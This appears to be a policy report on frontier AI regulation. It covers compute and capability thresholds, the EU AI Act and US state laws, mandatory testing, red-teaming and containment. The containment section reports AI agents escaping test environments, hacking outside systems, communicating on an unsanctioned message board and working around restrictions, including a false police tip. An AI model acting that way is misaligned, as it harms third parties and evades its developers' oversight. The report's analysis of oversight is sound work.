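Suppose the best model scores 65 on a regulator's scale, the cut-off is 55, and a company's model scores 60. A year later the best model scores 90 and the regulator has raised the cut-off to 75. The company's model drops out of the regulated group, but if it could help someone attack a hospital before, it still can. It may even be more useful to an attacker now, because people often find better tools and instructions for an old model.

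Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the cut-off every six months, raising it so that it keeps separating the most advanced models from the rest. They accept that some models will then fall below it, and they see little sense in lowering it while models keep improving. Their approach follows the wording of the AI Act, since a model is no longer among the most advanced once many others have passed it.

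Their updates would also replace tests that have become too easy. A regulator that tied its threshold to harm would need to replace those tests too, but it would set the new cut-off at the score that represents the same danger as before. It would raise the cut-off only if models at that level had become less dangerous, for instance because hospitals had fixed the flaws those models could exploit.

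A regulator can use a reference model to set either a fixed or a moving cut-off. If it picks GPT-4o and never changes it, every later model at least as capable has to comply. If it picks a new reference model twice a year, the cut-off changes each time. Even a permanent reference model only fixes a level of capability, and someone still has to work out how much harm a model at that level could do.

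One good reason to consider a relative line is that it directs attention to new models, whose dangers people have had the least time to discover. Another is that when many equally capable models are already available, one more may add little to the total risk. A relative line also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable, whereas a fixed line covers more developers as training gets cheaper. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small companies might give up on products if they couldn't manage even a basic audit.

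Those reasons mostly support extra scrutiny for the newest models, and are not grounds for releasing developers of older models from their duties. A regulator could apply a duty when a model is either close to the frontier or above a fixed level of danger. To limit the burden, it could let developers of older models rely on earlier test results unless something important has changed.

### Safety margins and cheap first tests

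Since a false negative can do much more harm than a false positive, a regulator that is unsure of its estimates should set the threshold below the point where it expects danger to begin. Koessler et al. and Caputo et al. would both widen this safety margin for harms that are more serious or harder to reverse. A wider margin requires more harmless systems to take the test, but cheap screening can reduce that burden.

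Testing 1,000 systems at €5 million each would cost €5 billion. If every system first takes a €10,000 set of benchmarks and only the 50 with the most worrying results go on to the full test, the total falls to €260 million. However, the first stage may let a dangerous system through. If the benchmarks catch 90 percent of dangerous systems and the full test catches half of those it receives, the two stages together catch 45 percent. The first cut-off should be low, because wrongly sending a harmless system on to the full test costs €5 million, while wrongly clearing a dangerous one costs €5 billion on average, since the full test would have had an even chance of preventing the €10 billion loss.

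METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, uses this approach. A developer can treat its model as safe from causing a catastrophe if the model meets three conditions:

- It scores below the leading models of early 2024 (an example date) on general tests, such as mathematics and programming.
- It scores well below both those models and human experts on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
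- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any one of these conditions, the developer has to start the expensive evaluations. The third could catch a specialised biology model that an average of general scores would miss.

The template leaves the cut-offs for companies to fill in, but lists scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test about biology laboratory procedures, the average expert scored 38.4 percent, OpenAI's o1 scored 33 percent and GPT-4o scored 20 percent. If a company set its cut-off at 12 percent, a model that scored 15 percent would need further evaluation, even though it scored well below the average expert.

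The margin also has to allow for progress between tests. METR would have developers in the second stage repeat the full evaluation for any model trained with at least four times as much effective compute as the last one they evaluated. They would also repeat it every six months, since better tools and techniques can improve a model after training. If capabilities can grow a lot in six months, they may exceed a narrow margin before the next test.

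Early-2024 scores are a fixed standard, so they avoid the problem of a moving cut-off. But using them probably sends a growing share of new models to the second stage, including many harmless ones. A regulator could respond by adding an intermediate test. Raising the cut-offs just to reduce the number of expensive evaluations would make them relative again.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

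Experts can estimate how likely an attack is and how often a test would catch the danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much a life is worth, or how much risk the public should bear so that other people can use a new product. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls the lack of widely agreed criteria for intolerable risk a persistent challenge.

Other industries offer no obvious number to copy. Many regulators limit an individual's yearly risk to one in a million, but for an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite yearly limits from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators used aviation to calculate an acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits, measuring benefits by airlines' revenue. That method would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue.

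According to Anterola and colleagues, the legal definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York cover events that kill or seriously injure over 50 people, and those that do over $1 billion of damage. These definitions specify how severe the harm must be but include no numerical probability, so a developer can't tell from them whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such harm is acceptable.

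Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the risk threshold, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, while the company collects the revenue. Companies should set one if regulators don't. The risk estimates still require companies' knowledge, and a regulator would need enough expertise to check those estimates.

The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recently took the same side. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable. The first of the ten gaps it identifies in the UK's AI safety framework is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and relies on companies' cooperation. If the institute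 thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer may not act.

The committee's report is not law. The committee's chair questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI on 30 November, and Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted that day. The central principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

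Taken literally, "always" means that the acceptable probability of loss of control is zero, and no test can show that a model meets that limit. Aviation regulators also want no crashes, but they gave engineers a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A British regulator would need a similar figure for loss of control, or a capability threshold instead, before it could tell a developer whether a model had to be tested.

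## Computing power, revenue and user numbers as triggers

The laws that cover the most advanced AI models start from quantities that are easy to count, rather than from an estimate of risk. All of them use training compute, the US states add the developer's revenue, and the EU can also consider how many people use a model.

California's SB 53 indicates what makes such a quantity useful as a trigger. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to update the definitions of who is covered. According to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test of hacking skill does badly on the first point, because nobody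 can test a model before it exists.

### Calculating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter needs about six operations for every token. The model uses about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the 10²⁶ that US states use.

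The developer can also calculate the total from the hardware. If it runs 10,000 chips for 35 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but uses 40 percent of that capacity for useful work, the total is again about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who knows how many chips the developer rented, and for how long, can therefore roughly check whether a declared figure is plausible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both methods.

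The laws differ slightly in what computing power they count. The total under Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes computing power used for anything meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The state laws count the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, but don't mention synthetic data.

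### The triggers in the EU and three US states

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue condition for the full duties | None | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Notifying the authorities | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | No filing for crossing the threshold | Large developers file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state, and renew it every two years | Same, renewed every year |
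| Start | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, most other duties of large developers from 2028 |

Only the first two of these regimes apply in December 2026. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted its law on 6 July, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois filing rules and dates in the table come from the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes its definitions of who is covered as "materially identical"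 to those in the other two states.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high US compute thresholds to President Biden's 2023 executive order. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used a high compute threshold.

### How a model gets in or out under EU law

To find out whether the EU's presumption applies, the developer must estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. If it plans to use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week notification period starts when it knows that, so it may have to notify the Commission before training has finished or even started. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

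The developer can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proving that the model does not match the most advanced ones, for instance with actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that somebody has to keep managing. The duties still apply while the developer contests the presumption, and end only if the Commission accepts its argument. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

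The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

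As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the example model, the cut-off is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, and the original counts as a systemic-risk model, the cut-off is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

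This threshold is very high. To reach 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the company would have to train the example model on nearly 7 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens of virology papers would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a twenty-thousandth of the original compute, yet might do more to make it dangerous. The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes it as primarily forward-looking. It also says the one-third figure is only indicative, so in principle it could treat a smaller but significant change differently.

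The state laws in California, New York and Illinois don't let officials extend the rules to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations because it turned out to be dangerous, or exempt one trained with more than 10²⁶ because it turned out to be mediocre. This makes it easier for developers to predict whether a model will be covered.

### What the revenue condition does

In the three states, anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has basic reporting duties. The fuller set applies only to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

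Revenue measures what a company can afford and is only weakly linked to danger. If a start-up earns $80 million in 2026, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2027, and earns $900 million that year, it becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028, although the model has been just as capable since it was trained. A laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing would never become one. The affiliates rule does at least stop a big company from avoiding the threshold by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

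California's lawmakers chose this trade-off knowingly. In the act's findings, they state that they aim to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledge that these companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and need additional legislation. An earlier version of the bill set a lower revenue threshold of $100 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

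The original version of New York's RAISE Act used a different financial test, covering models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As computing gets cheaper, a developer could eventually train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million, and that version of the law would not have covered it.

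Any sharp threshold encourages companies to avoid it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports concern that companies will stop training just below 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

### How well compute tracks capability

The case for compute is that developers know the figure early and can calculate it easily, and that more compute tends to produce a more capable model. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach at present. The main objections were familiar by February 2025, when LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as undermining compute thresholds.

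Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so the research group Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The correlation between compute and scores is therefore real, and close enough to tell a model trained with 10²³ FLOP from one trained with 10²⁵, but too loose to sort models near a threshold. For example, two models below the EU's threshold scored as if they were above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, and one of Meta's Llama 3 models used 6.3 × 10²⁴ but scored like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵.

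Better algorithms make this worse over time. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one year would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later, and its developer would no longer have to notify anybody. Epoch had to allow for this in its estimates by leaving out older models that got less performance from each unit of compute.

Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's output to train a small one with similar abilities, takes particularly little computing power and so can keep a model under the threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs around 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.2 × 10²³. Even if the developer counts both, as the EU requires, the total is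 about a ninth of the EU's threshold. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out the definition of knowledge distillation in New York's original bill, but the amended act has no such definition.

These totals all exclude the compute a model uses after training. With the same training compute, a model may solve much harder problems in an hour than in a minute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 work this way, and Epoch did not try to estimate their training compute from benchmarks because the usual relationship between the two might not hold.

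Small specialised models are the most serious gap for a regulator worried about weapons. Epoch searched for biology, audio and game-playing models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none that had been publicly disclosed. Lowering the threshold might not help, because the EU's rules cover only general-purpose models. The Commission says that a model that can only forecast weather or simulate physical systems is out of scope, even if it took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the same reasoning, a model that could only design proteins would be out of scope, and the Commission could not bring it in by designating it. The state laws have a similar limit, since a "frontier model" must have general output and be trained on a broad data set.

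These objections support the limited role that Koessler and colleagues give compute, as a first filter before capability tests. The AI Act's recital takes a similar approach, describing the figure as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

### How many models are above each threshold

According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, Epoch's list of models estimated to have used at least 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries from 12 developers in June 2025. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). Eight of the others had no numerical estimate.

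The list also shows how hard it is for outsiders to verify compute. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For Claude Opus 4 it gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so outsiders cannot tell from this estimate whether the model is above California's threshold. The figure may be easy to check for an inspector with access to the company's records.

The numbers have grown since then. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected in April that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* put the number above the higher threshold at "only a handful", but did not list them.

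Forecasts point to much larger numbers:

| Threshold | Date | Forecast number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) | Epoch AI |

The first row comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by the research organisation GovAI. The others come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which includes only notable models and counts all versions built on one training run as one model. If Crowell & Moring's "handful" is accurate, the increase so far looks closer to Epoch's conservative scenario.

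Epoch's main scenario assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold every year. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, which is the difference between the EU and US thresholds. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵, at about twice that figure. Less than two years later, Grok-3 reached 46 times the threshold. A regulator that keeps its threshold fixed will therefore have to supervise far more models, many of them well behind the best.

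### Who can change the numbers

| Number | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' Council can block within three months (or six, if extended) |
| EU: one third for modified models | European Commission | New guidelines |
| California: 10²⁶ and $500 million | State Legislature | A new law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027 |
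| New York: the same | State Legislature | A new law, with yearly recommendations from the supervising office from 2028 |
| Illinois: the same | State Legislature | A new law, with yearly recommendations from the emergency management agency from 2029 |

The EU's procedure is faster in principle. An earlier version of California's bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises the supervising office to make implementing rules, but the figure of 10²⁶ is in the act itself, so changing it probably takes another vote. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, still lists which companies California should cover as a design choice to be made.

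The Commission has been slow to use its faster procedure. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

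The European Union's compute threshold does not appear to have changed since. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postpones the duties for high-risk systems and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies, but its published summary does not mention the threshold. In October, Rijo still gave the figure as 10²⁵.

A tenfold increase in the threshold would put 23 of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch's list below it, including both models from Mistral, the French developer, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵. Those 23 models would be no less dangerous than before, and the Commission can already exempt models that have fallen behind, though officials have to examine each case. The Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to change over time, and when a developer contests the presumption, it considers how far the model's compute exceeds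 the threshold. The developer of a 1.2 × 10²⁵ model would therefore have a much better case in 2026 than in 2023.

### Counting users

Widespread use can make even an unremarkable model risky. If a popular assistant gives slightly biased advice about job applicants, the harm depends more on how many employers use it than on how it compares with the best models. Annex XIII of the AI Act therefore includes reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. The Commission still has to designate the model, so passing that number does not create duties automatically.

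*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a more developed trigger. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Providers would report their user figures only once these passed a threshold, which would spare small providers the work. The figures would cover people who use the provider's own apps and people who reach the model through an API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. The Commission would then calibrate the level of reach that matters, and consider reach alongside capabilities, safety benchmarks and compute.

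A model's users are hard to count. Suppose three companies build apps on one model through its API, and each app has 2 million users. The model has reached between 2 and 6 million people, depending on how many use more than one app, and its provider may see only three customers. If the provider has published the weights, it may not know who is running the model. Zalando and the Commission could not agree on the number of users even though Zalando was a single shop that ran its own website.

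Counting only direct users also leaves out some of the people a system affects. A bank's software may turn down an applicant who has never used it. A user who runs a thousand copies of an agent counts once, although the copies could do far more damage than a thousand people asking for recipes. Unlike compute, reach is known only after release, so it can't trigger a test that must happen before release. It fits better as a reason to add duties later, when a model that nobody thought important becomes widely used.

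A trigger of this kind probably won't be introduced soon. The Commission's internal note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to set aside in 2026.

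## Mandatory testing and red-teaming before release

Developers and regulators use testing to find out whether a model that crosses a compute threshold is dangerous or merely large. A law that requires testing has to cover several steps, and a vague rule for one step can undermine the others.

### From notice to release

Suppose a company is training a model that will cross the threshold, and plans to sell it from 1 June.

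| Step | What happens | What the law must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company tells the regulator that the model will cross the threshold | The deadline, and whether it comes before training ends |
| Test plan | The company lists the dangers, the tests and the results that would count as worrying | Whether the regulator approves the plan, and whether the company can change it after seeing results |
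| Capability tests | Testers measure the best the model can do | The tools, time, computing budget and number of attempts |
| Red-teaming | People and programs try to get past the safeguards | The hours, the expertise and the version they attack |
| Outside testing | Testers from another organisation repeat or extend the work | Who qualifies, who pays and what access they get |
| Report | The company sends the results to the regulator | The deadline, and whether to include unfinished or abandoned tests |
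| Decision | Somebody decides whether the model can go on sale | Who decides, and by what standard |
| Retesting | The company repeats tests after a change | Which changes make the old results invalid |

The number of attempts allowed in a capability test can determine its outcome. Suppose a model completes a certain break-in on 20 percent of its attempts, and the company needs extra safeguards if the test result is 50 percent or more. The result is 20 percent if testers allow one attempt, but 67 percent if they allow five and count any success (1 − 0.8⁵, assuming independent attempts). A company that chooses the number of attempts can therefore choose whether it needs the safeguards. As with anchors, the number should match what a real attacker could manage.

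Capability tests often use a version of the model with few safeguards, while red-teamers try to get the same dangerous help from the version customers will use. Their chance of success depends on how many hours they spend. If a skilled person finds a way past the safeguards once in every 1,000 hours on average, one red-teamer working for a week has about a 4 percent chance of finding it. Ten people working for two weeks have about a 55 percent chance. Either effort would satisfy a law that required red-teaming without setting a minimum.

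Results also go out of date. If the company lets the model control a web browser in August, the tests from May no longer cover the product on sale.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. The article sets no budget, number of tests or pass mark, and doesn't mention outside testers.

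The Code of Practice, which is optional to sign, supplies much of the missing detail (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists examples from the Code, such as giving the model more computing time. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) generally allows a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

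METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a schedule for an imaginary developer:

- From the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs quick tests at set points. These include every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and the moments before new teams get access or the model gets new tools.
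- The developer carries out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and another whenever there is a material change in the model or how people can use it.
- It repeats the full assessment at least every six months for its most capable model on the market. It can skip this if nothing relevant has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as one it has already assessed.

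A model whose effective compute grew from 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would pass three of the doublings. METR chose this trigger as an example, and a developer would have to justify its own.

METR also shows how a test result could lead to further duties. In its example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the risk tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have strong protection against theft of the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking skills.

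Under the Code, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but doesn't have to wait for permission to release the model. The Commission can intervene after release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

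### When outsiders must do the testing

Signatories of the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if they have shown that a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2025).

The first exception saves work when a company releases a minor update. The second is harder to police, because a company that would rather avoid outside testers has little reason to look hard for them. It may also apply most often where outside testing matters most, since few people are qualified to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and some of them already work for developers.

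Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator who can use only the finished product may see it refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, but not learn whether it could do so without its safeguards.

Outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by listing the minimum access for each type of test.

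### Where the US state laws require a test

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe any particular test. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments and report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none did, the developer can report that and still comply.

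California requires a developer to run a test only if the developer has promised to run it. A company that promises in its framework to run 50 practice break-ins before each release has to run them, while one that promises its experts will "review" each model's capabilities may not have to run any. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid specific promises, which are the easiest to break.

California lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that the technology changes too quickly for anyone to be confident about fixed rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules, so there too the content of the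 tests depends largely on what each developer writes in its framework. Competition might push developers towards more detailed frameworks if customers compare them, but vague frameworks also cost developers less.

### Models in use before release

A model can do harm before anyone buys it. A developer's staff may use a new model for months to write code and run experiments, and testers may deliberately give it hacking tools. A law that requires tests only before sale does not address harm during this period.

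Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts developers' internal tests outside the Act, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On this reading, the Commission could not act on a dangerous model when it escaped from a test in April, but could act when the same model went on sale in June.

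There are also good arguments that the duties apply before release. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and require the developer to assess systemic risk continuously from then on. Developers may also have to notify the Commission before training ends, so at least one duty clearly applies before release. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could decide that the notification rule is a special case.

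The exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. If an agent broke out of a simulation, its developer could argue that the developer never intended to test anything in the real world. The Act is even less clear about a model that a company never sells, because its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market.

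Reuters (December 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

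California's law more explicitly requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of that risk, though it still designs those assessments itself.

Some US proposals would bar laboratories from using a new model in their own research until the public had used it for three to nine months. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that this would help, because ordinary customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. Lorica is more open to requiring an evaluation before a model helps to build its successor, but asks who would set the criteria. The doubt about public release seems justified, because the dangers of internal use depend on what a model can access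 inside the company. Tests should cover that access.

### Tests that need containment

Some of the best-documented incidents happened during testing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that in the July attack on Hugging Face, two of OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a UK parliamentary committee, wrote in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Lorica reports that in September another internal OpenAI model used a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its defences.

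In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

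Good elicitation makes containment more important. Testers looking for a model's maximum hacking ability may remove its safeguards, give it powerful tools and allow it repeated attempts. If the model escapes during such a test, it will be in its most dangerous form. A law that required thorough tests but left containment to the developer could therefore increase the risk in the short term.

A law could require testers to use copies of websites and networks, check the isolation before the test begins, watch for activity outside the test environment, and be able to stop the run. The law also needs a deadline for notifying anyone affected, which would have mattered in Philadelphia. OpenAI's defences now include cutting off live internet access, several layers of isolation, and using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in them.

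Containment can make a test less realistic. A sealed copy of a hospital's network won't have staff who click on malicious links, so a model may do worse against it than against the real hospital. Lorica accepts that researchers need realistic environments, but argues that this doesn't justify unrestricted access to outside systems. If a copy leaves out something important, adding a safety margin is better than experimenting on a hospital that hasn't agreed to take part.

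### Staff, cost and delay

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to Stan. If it took six people three months to test one model thoroughly, the whole unit could test 24 models a year, provided it did no other work. Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above the EU's compute threshold in June 2025. The unit therefore has to rely mainly on developers' reports and choose a few models to examine itself. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to run evaluations on its behalf, but developers may be trying to hire the same scarce experts.

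Britain has a similar shortage. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, compared the AI Security Institute's budget of £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. The spending is more than 25,000 times the budget. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the problem, because building another data centre doesn't make a model harder to test. A better measure would be the number of dangerous models per qualified tester.

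Private testing firms could add capacity. Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies, which took payment from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top ratings to many bad securities before the financial crisis. Lorica prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

There is little public evidence on what mandatory tests cost or how long they delay a release, and the delay could easily cost more than the tests. Suppose a model would earn €100 million a month, and a €5 million red-teaming exercise delays its release by four weeks. The developer loses up to €92 million in revenue, plus the fee. If society lost as much as the developer, the full cost would be €97 million. For a perfect test and a possible loss of €10 billion, the probability of that loss at which the test becomes worth requiring would rise from 0.05 percent,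 counting only the fee, to nearly 1 percent. The cost to society is probably smaller, because some customers would buy later or use another model. A regulator can shorten the delay by letting outside testers start during training, though they still have to check the final version.

Anthropic recently accepted a longer delay, putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). This suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of a few weeks, but Anthropic chose its own timing and is ahead of most of its rivals. A smaller company might find the same delay much harder.

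### Proposals for mandatory testing

In the same essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. The law would require outside testing and allow the government to block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

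Evaluators inside an AI company could help most before a model's release, because they could see the model while staff were still experimenting with it. Anthropic has begun giving METR's researchers access similar to that of its own employees. But a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, which is a reason to require this access by law.

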